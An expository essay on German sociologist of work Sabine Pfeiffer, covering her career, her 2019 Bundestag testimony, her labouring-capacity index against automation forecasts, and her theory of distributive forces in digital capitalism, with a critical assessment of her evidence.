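# Sabine Pfeiffer, sociologist of work: her career, main works and views on artificial intelligence

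## From toolmaker to university chair: education, posts and advisory work

Sabine Pfeiffer, born in 1966, is a German sociologist of work. She holds the chair of sociology for technology, work and society at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), and since April 2026 she has chaired the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt). The sociology of work studies what people do in their jobs, how companies organise and supervise them, and how new machines and software affect skills and power. Its researchers interview employees and managers, spend time in factories and offices, and analyse surveys. Pfeiffer trained as a toolmaker and worked for years with computer-controlled factory machines before she began a degree.

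### School, workshop and degree

Pfeiffer was born in Unna, near Dortmund, according to the library data in EconBiz's *Sabine Pfeiffer*. She attended a Gymnasium, the type of German school that leads to university, but left in the 11th grade. In bidt's *Portrait*, written by the journalist Janina Gerhardt-Riemer in April 2023, Pfeiffer recalls that her family and friends disliked the plan, which only encouraged her. In 1983, when youth unemployment was high, she found an apprenticeship as a toolmaker, a trade that makes the moulds, dies and fixtures factories use to produce parts in series. She was the first and only woman in the training company.

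Computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools, in which a program guides the cutting tool, were then arriving in workshops. After the apprenticeship, Pfeiffer worked in technical support and training for these machines and for 3D measuring machines. She was working with digital technology about a decade before she began to research it.

In 1992 she went back to school for a technical university-entrance certificate, mainly, she says, to prove to herself that she could do it. She then enrolled in production engineering but gave it up because the course was remote from practice and taught technology that industry had long since dropped. She switched to sociology, with philosophy and psychology, at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university. She wanted to take what she learned about society back into industry, not to become an academic. Her master's thesis dealt with the internet,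 and her early book *Dem Spürsinn auf der Spur* (1999) examined the role of intuition in the work of information brokers, who search for information online for clients.

The English version of Pfeiffer's university page, *Prof. Dr. Sabine Pfeiffer*, dates her "promotion" (from *Promotion*, the German word for a doctorate) to 2003. The German National Library dates the doctoral thesis to 2004, at Hagen. The 346-page thesis, *Arbeitsvermögen* (2004), is about what workers bring to a job beyond formal knowledge, and its subtitle translates as "a key to the analysis of (reflexive) informatisation". According to the chairman who introduced her at a parliamentary hearing, she completed her Habilitation in 2009 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 7. Sitzung*, 2019). This is a second large piece of research that traditionally qualifies German academics for a professorship. The university page also mentions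 a "PhD" on the "dialectics of fabric and body", which is almost certainly a mistranslated reference to the Habilitation, and "fabric" should read "material".

### From the ISF to Nuremberg

From 2000 to 2010 Pfeiffer worked at the Institut für Sozialwissenschaftliche Forschung in Munich (ISF München), a registered association outside the universities that studies work with public funding. *Institut für Sozialwissenschaftliche Forschung e.V. (ISF)*, a page by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research, lists a study of how online platform firms organise their engineering departments among the institute's current projects. At ISF München she studied skills, technology and the spread of information systems through work. Pfeiffer (2005) complained that research on work, a discipline shaped by industrial machinery, still lacked an adequate concept of technology.

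She also sat on the institute's governing board. Her exact years on the board are unclear, but they overlapped with her first professorship. *Sabine Pfeiffer, University of Applied Sciences*, a profile from about 2012 on the website of Gerpisa, an international network of car-industry researchers, lists her in both roles.

That first professorship, from 2010 to 2014, was at the Hochschule München, a university of applied sciences, where she taught innovation and creative development. She moved to the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart in 2014 and to FAU in 2018. (The chairman of the 2019 hearing also named Bochum among her earlier chairs. Neither Pfeiffer's university page nor bidt's biography mentions it.)

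Much of this period coincided with the debate over Industrie 4.0. The term, which its backers presented at the Hannover trade fair in 2011, refers both to factories that run with networked machines and data and to the German programme to promote them. The suffix "4.0" was soon applied to many other subjects, from work to education. In *Diskursmacht und technologischer Wandel*, Pfeiffer criticises participants in the debate for treating technology as an outside force to which society merely responds. Drawing on her interviews, she also told the Bundestag in 2019 that department heads put "4.0" or "agile" in front of a proposal because it makes funding easier to get.

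Her chair belongs to FAU's Nuremberg Campus of Technology, and she is also the campus's speaker, according to Ingram Academic, which distributes the English edition of her 2021 book on digital capitalism. The chair has a team of about fifteen and, according to FAU's *Chair of Sociology (Technology – Labour – Society)*, a laboratory with humanoid robots, augmented reality and learning systems. Pfeiffer has brought workers into a robotics lab at the university to try out different robots and consider where they would want digital help in their own companies. bidt reports that the participants were struck by how much work someone has to do before a robot is of any use.

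Since 2018 her projects have extended well beyond factory work. Her entry in FAU's research database, *Prof. Dr. Sabine Pfeiffer*, lists a study of agile project work (2018 to 2021), a quantitative study of how people relate to AI (2021 to 2022) and a current project on digitalisation in healthcare, which runs until April 2028.

### Priority programme 2267 and the bidt

The healthcare project is part of the DFG's priority programme 2267, "The Digitalisation of Working Worlds", the largest undertaking she leads. In a priority programme, the DFG sets a theme for several years and researchers at different institutions compete for projects within it. According to the call on H-Soz-Kult, a German portal for historians, Pfeiffer proposed this one with Michael Henke, Martina Heßler, Martin Krzywdzinski and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. The programme began on 1 October 2020 and runs to 30 April 2028.

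The five began by criticising their own fields. According to FAU's *Projekt DFG*, research on digitalisation is fragmented by discipline and fixed on single technical phenomena, such as robots or platforms, so nobody studies the whole. The programme treats digitalisation as a "systemic transformation", a change that could reach every institution of a society organised around work, unevenly and with contradictory effects. DFG's *Coordination Funds* splits this into three dynamics: society prepares the change, technology enables it, and people then negotiate over it and cope with it. With an electronic patient file, for example, cost pressure on hospitals prepares the change, software makes it possible, and nurses, doctors and managers argue over how to use it.

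In the first of two stages, from 2020 to 2023, the projects investigated particular phenomena and tried to make their results usable across disciplines. The second stage was supposed to produce a common account that was both historical and about society as a whole, as Pfeiffer, Nicklich and Henke explain in a volume of first-stage results. The DFG lists projects on widely varied topics, including machine vision at work, autonomy and control in medical centres and airports, and gender inequality. Pfeiffer holds the coordination funds, which pay for links between the disciplines, support for young researchers and equal opportunity measures.

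It is not yet clear whether the programme's more than 30 projects will together produce one theory. In July 2026 the organisers called for papers for a closing conference in 2027, where they still want to work out the concept of digital transformation, "more systematically" than at their 2024 meeting. In the same call, they warn against letting the recent pace of AI determine what the concept means, and write that looking at single technologies and their speed explains little (DFG-Schwerpunktprogramm 2267, 2026).

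The second institution is the bidt, an institute of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities that studies digital technology in general. It was running over 30 interdisciplinary projects across Bavaria when Pfeiffer joined its board of directors in February 2023. The bidt expected her to help most with research on the connections between society, the economy and work. On 1 April 2026, as part of a restructuring at the bidt, she succeeded Alexander Pretschner as chair of the board. She continued to teach, holding her weekly research seminar in Nuremberg in the summer term of 2026.

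### The Bundestag hearing of 2019

Pfeiffer's best-documented policy advice dates from 11 February 2019, when she appeared before a commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on vocational training in the digital world of work. The commission was made up of members of parliament and appointed experts, and was due to produce recommendations. It had invited Pfeiffer as one of three outside experts, alongside Britta Matthes of the IAB, the research institute of the federal employment agency, and Dirk Werner of the German Economic Institute (IW) in Cologne, which is close to employers.

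She based her remarks on interviews in companies, which she described as a small sample. She reported that managers often do not understand the technologies they buy. They underestimate how much a company has to adapt a system before it is useful, so they buy it piecemeal, impose it from above and rely on consultants who give everyone much the same advice. The experiments take place in acquired start-ups or favoured departments, while ordinary employees watch from outside and remark on the smart coffee corners. Some were more seriously worried that, because car plants compete for investment, a plant that had tried unprofitable "4.0" projects would enter the next round with worse productivity figures.

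She also pointed out that German companies may lower the skill level of their own jobs when they install such software, without deciding to and usually without noticing. Much of the software comes from the United States, where developers can't count on workers having three years of vocational training, so they design for unskilled users and prescribe every step.

Among employees, she had met scepticism but not the fear that politicians and journalists often attribute to them. They had seen new technology arrive at their workplace without anyone asking them about it. She told the commission about a plant manager who wondered whether he could trust his production workers with a tablet, though they were running eight robots. The sociologist Heike Solga, a member of the commission, objected that people who use digital technology in private are often careless too, and hand over fingerprints and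 photographs without thinking. Pfeiffer largely agreed but put more of the blame on the design of consumer services. She said everyone, including executives, needed training in data protection. She also wanted people to learn to recognise when a machine-learning system's recommendation cannot be right, and to refuse to follow it.

Her main remedy was co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), the legal right of German employees to a say in company decisions. They exercise it chiefly through works councils elected by the staff of a workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement on some matters, such as working hours or technology that can monitor employees, but only has to inform or consult it on others. Pfeiffer told the commission that on digitalisation, councils have real power only over personal data and similar questions. She wanted councils involved earlier and employees to take part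 directly in trials of new systems, with the legal rights kept as a basis.

Jens Brandenburg, a member of parliament for the liberal FDP, found this too simple. In his view, she had caricatured managers as ignorant, and in large companies even the smallest training course has to go through the co-determination procedure. Pfeiffer conceded that she had exaggerated to fit fifteen minutes, but replied that bureaucratic trench warfare happens after relations between the two sides have already gone wrong. That may be so, but Werner then raised cases that can cause trouble even when relations are good, such as whether it counts as working time when apprentices take a laptop home and look at it in the evening. Somebody has to decide, and a council with a veto can cause delays. Pfeiffer cited comparative studies, without naming any, that link functioning co-determination with better training and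 more innovation. Even if the studies are sound, the link may exist only because well-run companies tend to have both.

She defended the German system of vocational training. Employers, unions and the state revise the official job profiles together, which in her view makes the revisions quick, accurate and acceptable to the industries concerned. People who learned a metal or electrical trade decades ago have kept up with several rounds of technological change because their initial training was broad. She was less happy with the state of the vocational schools and with the vendors' certificates that companies buy when they don't know what else to teach.

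On university access, Pfeiffer drew on her own history, arguing that someone who started as she did, with an intermediate certificate and an apprenticeship, could work for years and still not be on equal terms with an 18-year-old straight from school. Barbara Dorn, another expert on the commission, had already countered that about 30 percent of new students now have a completed apprenticeship, and Werner added that every German state admits people with vocational qualifications to university. Pfeiffer accepted that the first step had been taken but thought there was a long way to go.

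Pfeiffer disagreed most with the other two experts about forecasts. Matthes had told the commission that machines could already do about 54 percent of the tasks in manufacturing. Pfeiffer was sceptical of all such figures. She argued that past data record gradual change and are of little use for predicting disruptive change. She also argued that a technology's effects depend on how a company uses it and can reverse after a few years, and that nobody in the 1970s could have predicted the job of web designer. She doubted the data behind the forecasts too, especially the labels researchers use to decide which tasks count as routine.

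Her example was the *Chemikant*, the skilled operator of a chemical plant. The operator would score low in surveys on how long people sit at a computer, despite handling one of the most digitalised workplaces there is. Werner, whose talk she had missed, had picked the same occupation. He said an official online tool rated it 100 percent replaceable, while the chemical companies were hiring more apprentices for it and planning their digitalisation around it.

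Although Pfeiffer warned against forecasts, she expected technology to change occupations far more often than to replace them. She thought participants in the debate overestimated the damage to production work and gave too little attention to ordinary office work and to lower and middle managers, whose personnel tasks software was starting to take over. In Germany, those management posts are also how people from the shop floor move up. Matthes's own figures fit Pfeiffer's view of production work only loosely. Manufacturing lost some 275,000 jobs between 1994 and 2014 as robots spread, although overall employment did not fall. Skilled workers who stayed lost pay, while managers and engineers gained.

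Besides criticising other people's statistics, Pfeiffer showed the commission a measure she had built from a large survey of working people in Germany. It measures how much their jobs require them to deal with change, complexity and the unforeseen. She calls what they need for this *Arbeitsvermögen*, or labouring capacity.

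## Labouring capacity: why experience matters even in assembly work

Labouring capacity has been Pfeiffer's central concept since her doctoral thesis. It covers experience, bodily skill and judgement in situations nobody planned for. She uses it to dispute the common forecast that machines will soon take over production jobs because they are routine.

### What the concept covers

Pfeiffer starts from Karl Marx's distinction between what labour costs and what it does. An employer buys labour power by the hour and can count it, but it is much harder to count how a worker frees a jammed part. Pfeiffer calls this qualitative side of work "labouring capacity", drawing on the German social theorists Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge. In *Digital Labour and the Use-value of Human Work*, Pfeiffer (2014) describes three levels of labouring capacity: the worker's own bodily action, the tools and materials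 (which can be virtual), and the organisation of work as people experience it.

Labouring capacity differs from a qualification, which an examiner can test and certify. In Pfeiffer's account, a worker without any certificate can have a great deal of labouring capacity.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi's concept of "tacit knowledge" is closer to labouring capacity. Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, as when a cyclist keeps balance without being able to state the rule. But tacit knowledge can include fixed habits, whereas Pfeiffer means the ability to deal with something that has not happened before and to learn from it. She looks at the machines and the company as well as the person.

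Pfeiffer takes most of her account of the worker's own action from Fritz Böhle, a sociologist at ISF München. In the 1980s, he and his colleague Milkau studied workers who were moving from conventional to computer-controlled machine tools, and found that they still relied on a feel for the machine and the material. Böhle calls this "subjectifying" action. Workers take in the situation with all their senses and feel their way forward, waiting for the machine to react. They trust a hunch when there is no time to think, and get to know a machine's quirks as they would a person's. Pfeiffer says good work needs both this and "objectifying" action, in which people gather data, think and then carry out a plan.

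Pfeiffer adds to Böhle's work an account of what jobs require of workers. In *Erfahrung oder Routine?*, Pfeiffer and Suphan (2015) argue that a job requires more subjectifying action the more its tools, materials and organisation change, and that people develop the capacity for it by working in such conditions. A company can therefore allow or prevent the development of labouring capacity, which isn't simply a gift that some workers have.

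### The case against "routine"

Economists who study technology and jobs usually divide occupations into tasks and classify the tasks. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane established this approach in 2003, when they asked why highly qualified employment had grown as computers spread. They concluded that computers replace people in routine tasks, such as repetitive assembly, and support them in non-routine ones, such as complex communication.

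In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University combined US labour-market data with the judgements of technical experts and concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. For some groups of machine setters and operators, they put the probability at 98 percent. The media soon turned the 47 percent figure into the claim that technology would replace every second job, although Frey and Osborne had said they were not making a forecast.

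Low-skilled industrial work, such as feeding machines or packing, made up about 23 percent of manufacturing employment in Germany in 2013, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a political foundation.

Pfeiffer's argument against these forecasts has four premises:

1. Forecasters treat routine tasks as replaceable but barely define routine.
2. Even repetitive assembly contains many small judgements that no instruction covers.
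3. Automation makes these judgements more important, because in a tightly linked plant a small fault can stop everything.
4. Companies rarely notice this work, so job classifications leave it out.

She concludes that production work is less exposed to automation than the forecasts suggest.

The first premise, that routine work can be automated, is hard to dispute. Pfeiffer (2018) writes in *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor* that researchers mostly equate routine with monotony. One of them, Alda, did try to define the term, and classed a task as routine if technology can already take it over completely. This makes the premise true by definition, so it gives no information about assembly work.

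Pfeiffer also finds the occupational categories too crude. Frey and Osborne's list groups machine setters, who prepare a machine for a job, with the operators who run it. She argues that a plant that almost runs itself might need fewer operators but would still need setters.

### What assembly workers do

The second premise depends on fieldwork. *Robots, Industry 4.0 and humans* (Pfeiffer, 2016) draws on 62 interviews at five German companies, as well as group discussions and shop-floor observations. Four supplied parts to the car industry, and the fifth, a small firm, built specialised machines one at a time. At one supplier, 90 percent of the assembly workers were unskilled or semi-skilled.

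Parts vary and tools wear down, so a setting that works today may not work tomorrow. One worker described adjusting a station by loosening it a little, watching how it reacts and turning it back, sometimes one step forward and two back. "You don't need muscle power, you need finesse," the worker said. Another said that the small switches on a conveyor belt often fail to spring back. When the machine reports a fault, the worker looks for the hidden switch and moves it a millimetre with a spanner, because fetching an electrician would take far too long.

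Experienced workers also notice problems early. They hear a slight change in the noise of the hall and know that a machine has a "belly ache" before they know why. They become suspicious of a sensor when its reading stays the same for too long.

Schedules also go wrong. At one supplier, the planners had arranged the presses so that workers would circulate from one to the next. But the presses ran for four to eight minutes, and one worker said the plan worked only on the computer. The workers had their own system, in which each helped a colleague until their own press opened. Elsewhere, the planning software showed parts in stock that nobody could find, and the assembly workers went looking for them.

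Pfeiffer's evidence for the third premise comes from a different site, the body shop of a large German carmaker, which by 2015 had one robot for every worker. A worker in charge of eight robots stepped in 20 to 30 times per shift, mostly to prevent faults rather than to repair them. Nine in ten of the workers had at least three years of vocational training. The fourth premise is also most convincing here, because when a worker prevents a stoppage, the figures show no downtime, and a manager who reads them would think the machine runs by itself.

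The fieldwork has weaknesses. The interviews date from 2006 and the last observations from about 2008, although Pfeiffer maintained in 2016 that the plants were still typical. The interviewers deliberately asked for situations in which subjectifying action stood out. Pfeiffer sums up the results in a grid that rates four kinds of experience for eleven areas of assembly work. All 44 boxes have a rating, and the lowest one available is "plays a role", so the grid can show where experience matters more but could not have shown that it doesn't matter. She also did not measure how much output a plant loses when inexperienced workers take over.

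Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson came closer to that question when they studied a car plant where productivity rose as the first shift learned its job. When the second shift started, it did not have to go through the same learning curve. They inferred that the plant had absorbed the knowledge. Pfeiffer objects that they never looked at how this happened, and that workers may have taught each other. That is plausible, but some of her own interviews support Levitt and his colleagues. One worker laughed that the company was dismantling machines the team had improved and moving them to another site, know-how included. Another team could never find which of 40 valves had a crack, so it persuaded the boss to have a mechanic replace all of them every six months, which turned the workers' experience into a maintenance schedule anybody can follow.

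### The labouring capacity index

Evidence from interviews rarely persuades people to doubt a figure like 47 percent, so Pfeiffer and Anne Suphan, a colleague at Hohenheim, calculated a figure of their own. They used a 2012 survey of about 20,000 working people in Germany, run by the federal institutes for vocational training (BIBB) and occupational safety (BAuA). From it they picked 18 questions that seemed to capture the need for experience.

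Three questions are about handling complexity (*sitCOM*), for example how often people have to solve problems or make difficult decisions on their own. Seven are about unpredictability (*sitUP*), including deadlines, interruptions, missing information and small errors that cost a lot of money. Another seven cover change over the previous two years (*strCOM*), such as new machines, new software, reorganisation and more stress. The last question is whether the job takes a long time to learn in the company, and it serves as a multiplier (*rEX*). Every component runs from 0 to 1, and so does the index:

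$$LC = \frac{sitCOM + sitUP + strCOM}{3} \times rEX$$

A hypothetical toolmaker scores 0.9 for complexity and 0.7 for unpredictability, and reports five of the seven changes, which gives 0.71. The average of the three scores is 0.77. If the job takes a long time to learn, the multiplier is 1 and the toolmaker's index is 0.77. If a short introduction is enough, the multiplier is 0 and so is the index, whatever the other 17 answers were. Pfeiffer says a zero means that a job needs very little experience compared with other jobs, not that it needs none.

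The average score across 17,479 people was 0.56, and 74 percent scored above 0.5, compared with 71.2 percent in the first version, from 2015. Technicians and master craftsmen averaged 0.64, slightly more than university graduates at 0.61. People with a vocational certificate averaged 0.54 and people without any qualification 0.38, but scores in this group varied very widely. That fits Pfeiffer's claim that a low formal qualification is a poor indicator of how simple a job is.

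Pfeiffer's slides for a talk at a statistics conference, *Prognosen zu Digitalisierung und Beschäftigung* (FAU, 2019), present the index alongside estimates by Dengler and Britta Matthes, who appeared with Pfeiffer at the Bundestag hearing. They had estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that machines could already do.

| Occupational field | Labouring capacity index | Tasks machines could do |
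|---|---|---|
| Core IT occupations | 0.70 | 40.7% |
| Engineers | 0.68 | 36.1% |
| Industrial mechanics and toolmakers | 0.63 | 74.3% |
| Chemical and plastics occupations | 0.58 | 89.8% |
| Teachers | 0.54 | 3.1% |
| Retail sales | 0.37 | 43.3% |
| Cleaning and waste disposal | 0.16 | 23.3% |

The 340 industrial mechanics and toolmakers in the sample, who work in Pfeiffer's own former trade, averaged 0.63, well above teachers. Dengler and Matthes estimated that machines could do 74.3 percent of their tasks. These figures can both be right, because one is a share of the tasks in an official job description and the other reflects how often the people in the job deal with problems and change. A company that automated three-quarters of the listed tasks might keep all its toolmakers busy with set-up and faults, or it might keep only half of them.

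One problem with the index is that its multiplier has a very large influence. Since 16.9 percent of people score zero, the rest must average about 0.67, and almost all the zeros must come from the single question about learning time. Much of the gap between toolmakers and cleaners may therefore reflect answers to that one question. Time pressure, interruptions and growing stress also raise the score, so a badly run workplace can look like a demanding one. None of the 18 questions is about hearing, touch or a feeling for the machine, which take up much of the assembly study. The survey also measures how often people face difficulties, not how well they cope, so the answers do not fully support Pfeiffer's inference that most German employees have developed the skills to handle the unexpected.

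In *Die Quantifizierung von Nicht-Routine*, Pfeiffer (2018) tested the index's "ecological validity", meaning whether it gives sensible results in real workplaces. She observed work at a car plant with 15,000 employees and a mould-making firm with 30, and gave the employees the index questions. In the car plant, she expected maintenance to score highest and assembly lowest, with machine work in between. She expected the mould-makers, who design one-off products and also run the machines, to score higher than all three. She then compared the scores with her observations and with the national survey. She concludes that the index is valid, at least for the four production tasks she examined. This supports the index as a measure of how demanding a job is, but has no bearing on whether demanding jobs survive automation.

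### Could a machine do the job another way?

Engineers can automate a job without copying how a person does it. A human driver relies on peripheral vision and a feel for the road, and Autor, Levy and Murnane saw driving as a limit of automation. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne cited the driverless car as evidence that the limit had moved. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, which shows that driving can be automated even though it is non-routine.

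This is a serious problem for Pfeiffer's argument, because Frey and Osborne did not base their estimate on routine alone. They also asked what engineers still find hard to automate, and named perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Pfeiffer herself notes that assembly in a cramped space might meet this standard. So proving that assembly is full of non-routine work doesn't challenge much of their method. The figures for cleaners are also a problem for her argument. Cleaners have the lowest score in the table, yet machines could do only 23.3 percent of their tasks. Low demands on experience evidently don't make a job easy to automate, so high demands are unlikely to protect one reliably.

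Pfeiffer's most direct reply is that the index is meant to show the limits of automation predictions, not to make them. That is fair, and it counters the argument that machines will replace production workers because their work is routine. But the same article's subtitle, "Why Production Jobs are Less Susceptible to Computerization than Assumed", is a claim about automation that the index can't support.

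Her better reply is that each additional robot in the body shop makes the plant more complex and more vulnerable, so the remaining people matter more. Ergonomists call this one of the "ironies of automation", because the more a company depends on technology, the more it needs skilled people for when the technology fails. She thinks more sensors won't solve this, because sensors break down too and fitting enough of them to catch every fault would make no sense. The last point is a judgement about cost, and costs change. Her other points are good reasons to expect that factories will keep needing experienced people, but they don't show how many. In the same body shop, the workforce shrank by 32 percent between 2001 and 2014 while automation rose by 25 percent, although strong unions prevented layoffs.

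Pfeiffer goes too far when she writes that robots cannot replace these human abilities, because her fieldwork shows only that the robots of the time did not replace them. She is more careful about individual workers, who she says still have reason to worry. She also cites a former Volkswagen personnel chief who put the cost of a robot at about five euros an hour.

Later researchers have questioned the 47 percent estimate. When Holger Bonin applied Frey and Osborne's approach to Germany in 2015, his numbers were only slightly lower, according to a lecture announcement for Pfeiffer by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. A year later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn accounted for differences in the work people do within the same occupation, and estimated that an average of 9 percent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk. Pfeiffer had already criticised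 the reliance on occupational labels for overlooking these differences.

In 2021 Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD studied how employment had changed in 21 countries since 2012. It had grown in all of them, but by only 6 percent in occupations with a high estimated risk of automation, compared with 18 percent in low-risk occupations. The risk estimates of the 2010s were therefore of some use for predicting which occupations would grow more slowly, even though the mass job losses didn't happen in those years. Researchers could test Pfeiffer's index in the same way, by comparing each occupation's score in 2012 with its change in employment since then.

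## Distributive forces: what Pfeiffer thinks is new about digital capitalism

In *Digitalisierung als Distributivkraft*, Pfeiffer (2021) argues that what is new about digital technology is its promise to help companies sell what they make. Selling is a growing problem for them, and she thinks this promise explains why the technology has spread so successfully. Forecasters in the 2010s asked how many workers machines would replace, but in her view companies have always used technology to replace labour and are good at it. Priority programme 2267 partly funded the book, which came out in English as *Digital Capitalism and Distributive Forces* (2022).

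### From productive to distributive forces

Pfeiffer models her term "distributive forces" on Marx's "productive forces", the means, knowledge and organisation with which a society produces. These include a loom, the weaver's skill and the way a factory divides up the work. In Marx's theory, workers create more value than they receive in wages, and the employer keeps the difference, the surplus value. The value in the cloth becomes money only when somebody buys it, a step Marxists call value realisation. Marx called the sale the commodity's *salto mortale*, or deadly leap, because without a buyer the employer has paid for the work in vain.

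Pfeiffer defines distributive forces as all the technology, organisation and activity that companies use to realise surplus value or to secure its realisation. Companies want to sell more and more, to be sure of selling in the long run, and to spend as little as possible on sales. Distributive forces are part of the productive forces, but Pfeiffer names them separately because she thinks they have become much more important. She rejects the idea that an age of production has given way to an age of distribution.

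She distinguishes three kinds:

- **Advertising and marketing** covers everything aimed directly at buyers. Much of it is older than the internet. During the Great Depression, staff at an American advertising agency wrote a book on "consumer engineering", which advised businesses to manufacture a supply of consumers. A recent example is retargeting, in which a shopper who has looked at a pair of shoes keeps seeing them on unrelated websites.
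- **Transport and warehousing** covers getting the goods to the buyer. Pfeiffer calculates that a 20-foot container holds about 41,250 T-shirts. In September 2020 it cost at most €1,000 to ship one from China to Germany, or 2.4 cents a shirt.
- **Control and prediction** connects production with the market. The main tool is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, such as SAP's, with which a company records its orders, stock, staff and costs in one system and plans from them.

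### Why companies can't stop

Pfeiffer's argument begins with competition. Each company tries to make more goods at a lower cost, partly by holding down wages. But most people buy goods with their wages. Owners spend their profits too, but part of that spending goes into new machines that make still more goods. Output therefore tends to grow faster than buying power, and companies compete for too few buyers. Credit hides the gap for a while. Outstanding consumer loans in the EU, excluding mortgages, rose from €330 billion in 1995 to €1,019 billion in 2008.

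A company can escape the sales problem for a time by reaching buyers before its rivals do, so it spends money on advertising, faster delivery and better forecasts. Its rivals have to follow or lose sales. Pfeiffer's example is ERP software. If all competitors install much the same system at about the same time, it can't solve the problem for all of them, but a company that refuses to install it will fall behind.

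Faster selling also lets a company use the same money more often. An invented shirt-maker, for example, has €1 million of capital. It spends this on cloth and wages and sells the shirts for €1,050,000, so it earns €50,000 per cycle. Making the shirts takes 60 days and selling them another 60. In a year of 360 days, the company completes three cycles and earns €150,000. If online advertising and quicker delivery cut the selling time to 30 days and cost €10,000 per cycle, the company completes four cycles, keeps €40,000 from each and earns €160,000. Then its rivals copy it, and the extra shirts push prices down, which costs every company another €5,000 per cycle.

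| Invented example | Cycles a year | Profit per cycle | Profit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has invested | 3 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| One company invests alone | 4 | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| All companies invest | 4 | €35,000 | €140,000 |
| One company refuses, all others invest | 3 | €45,000 | €135,000 |

Once every company has invested, they all earn less than at the start. But none of them can go back, because a company that returned to the old methods would earn only €135,000. Together they also make a third more shirts than before, and they have to sell them. This is why Pfeiffer thinks digital technology makes the sales problem worse overall, even when it helps a particular company.

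The companies that provide advertising or transport are under the same pressure. Freight is cheap only when ships sail full, so shipping companies need a constant flow of goods, whether or not people need them. According to the industry figures Pfeiffer cites, airlines use only 49 percent of their freight capacity.

The argument is weakest on buying power. If prices in the invented example fell by only €1,000 per cycle, every company would gain from the investment, so the trap depends on how many more shirts people will buy. Many economists would expect companies with unsold goods to cut prices or produce less. Marxists have disputed Marx's calculations of how production and consumption fit together since Rosa Luxemburg.

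Pfeiffer's figures on clothing are good evidence that the industry has persuaded people to buy far more clothes, but not that a growing share goes unsold. She reports that world textile production doubled in 20 years and puts the growth at 5 percent a year, though doubling in 20 years is about 3.5 percent a year. She contrasts this with Germany, where the number of garments bought per person grew by only 0.8 percent a year between 2014 and 2019. But this compares world production with purchases in one rich country. Over the same 20 years, clothing consumption per person worldwide rose from 7 to 13 kilograms, so purchases roughly kept pace with production.

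### Where AI fits

In the book, Pfeiffer places AI mostly under control and prediction, where companies use it to find out who will buy what. She imagines a customer who wants a car with pale-yellow paint and purple leather seats. Carmakers can build this car today, since a single manufacturer may produce more than 1,000 variants of a vehicle in a year. But a machine-learning system trained on past orders would calculate that hardly anybody wants this combination, and the company would stop keeping the paint and leather in stock.

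Algorithms also do part of the selling, auctioning advertising space and adjusting the price within seconds. According to a Deloitte study that Pfeiffer cites, automated systems handled about 65 percent of advertising spending worldwide in 2019. AI replaces human labour here too, in this case people who sold advertisements or decided where to place them. Pfeiffer expects companies to automate this work because it has become expensive, which is also why they automated factories.

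### The evidence

If selling has become more important, companies should be devoting a growing share of their money and staff to it. Pfeiffer's figures on spending are mixed. German businesses spent around €35 billion on advertising in 2019, or just over 1 percent of GDP, up from 0.84 percent in 2015. But between 1995 and 2014, as the commercial internet spread, the share fell from 0.85 to 0.65 percent. She thinks the dot-com crash and the financial crisis probably caused the fall. The figures come from two reports by the German advertising association, and the jump from 0.65 percent in 2014 to 0.84 percent in 2015 suggests that the association did not count the same things in both, so it would be unwise to treat them as one trend.

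The software figures are also a problem for her thesis. The share of German companies using ERP systems fell from 56 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2019. Pfeiffer attributes this to a saturated market and, in part, to cloud services. Saturation might explain why use stopped growing, but not why it fell by almost half. Official figures on big-data analysis fit her thesis better, since companies seem to have become more interested in their customers than in their own operations. Between 2016 and 2018, the analysis of companies' own data fell from 40 to 20 percent, while the analysis of social media data rose from 36 to 47 percent.

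Companies take large risks to improve their control of sales. In 2018 the sweet-maker Haribo introduced a new SAP system whose stock control and logistics did not yet work properly, so supermarket shelves sometimes stayed empty for days.

Pfeiffer also compares key figures from the 2019 annual reports of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and three other corporations. She sorts the main digital business models and technologies by their use as distributive forces, and finds that most give priority to selling. She calls these analyses illustrations and says that a full account would require a research programme. Her description is right, because eight hand-picked companies can't show a shift across the economy, though they can show that the concept helps to tell Google's business from Apple's.

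Her data on occupations are more relevant to that. She concludes from quantitative analyses that the growing importance of distributive forces is also visible in occupations and jobs. The German edition has a separate section on this, but the English table of contents doesn't list one, although she still announces the analysis in the introduction. Such data also need careful interpretation, because a factory that hands its warehouse to a logistics company adds to the logistics workforce without anybody doing a different job.

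### What it costs the planet

Pfeiffer distinguishes relative overproduction, producing more than people can buy, from absolute overproduction, producing more than the planet can bear. The two can move in opposite directions, because the better companies get at selling, the fewer goods they have left over and the more resources they use. Clothing is again the clearest case. German charities complain that much of the clothing people donate is now too poor in quality to be worn again.

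She doubts that companies can solve this one by one. A manufacturer that takes ecology seriously has higher costs and still has to compete with those that don't. Rules can help, but if they differ between countries, production may move to wherever they are weakest. In her last chapter, she asks whether society can use digital technology, and AI in particular, without turning it into a destructive force. Her argument gives little reason to expect efficiency alone to help. A better forecast may save a company from making 1,000 unwanted shirts, but if it spends the savings on advertising, it may sell 2,000 more.

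### Schiller and Staab

Pfeiffer uses the term "digital capitalism", which Dan Schiller, an American historian of economics and technology, introduced in a 1999 book. He described how large corporations wanted a network for all their business, from production planning to advertising, and how governments helped by handing telecommunications to private owners. The internet had come out of military research. In his account, companies and the state used the technology to reorganise the economy, so technology was not the original cause.

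Pfeiffer agrees with Schiller about this, but objects that he describes the fit between the internet and the market without explaining it. Schiller noted that control over distribution often leads to market power, but he didn't make it the centre of his theory. Pfeiffer adds that companies wanted the network so badly because they were already struggling to sell.

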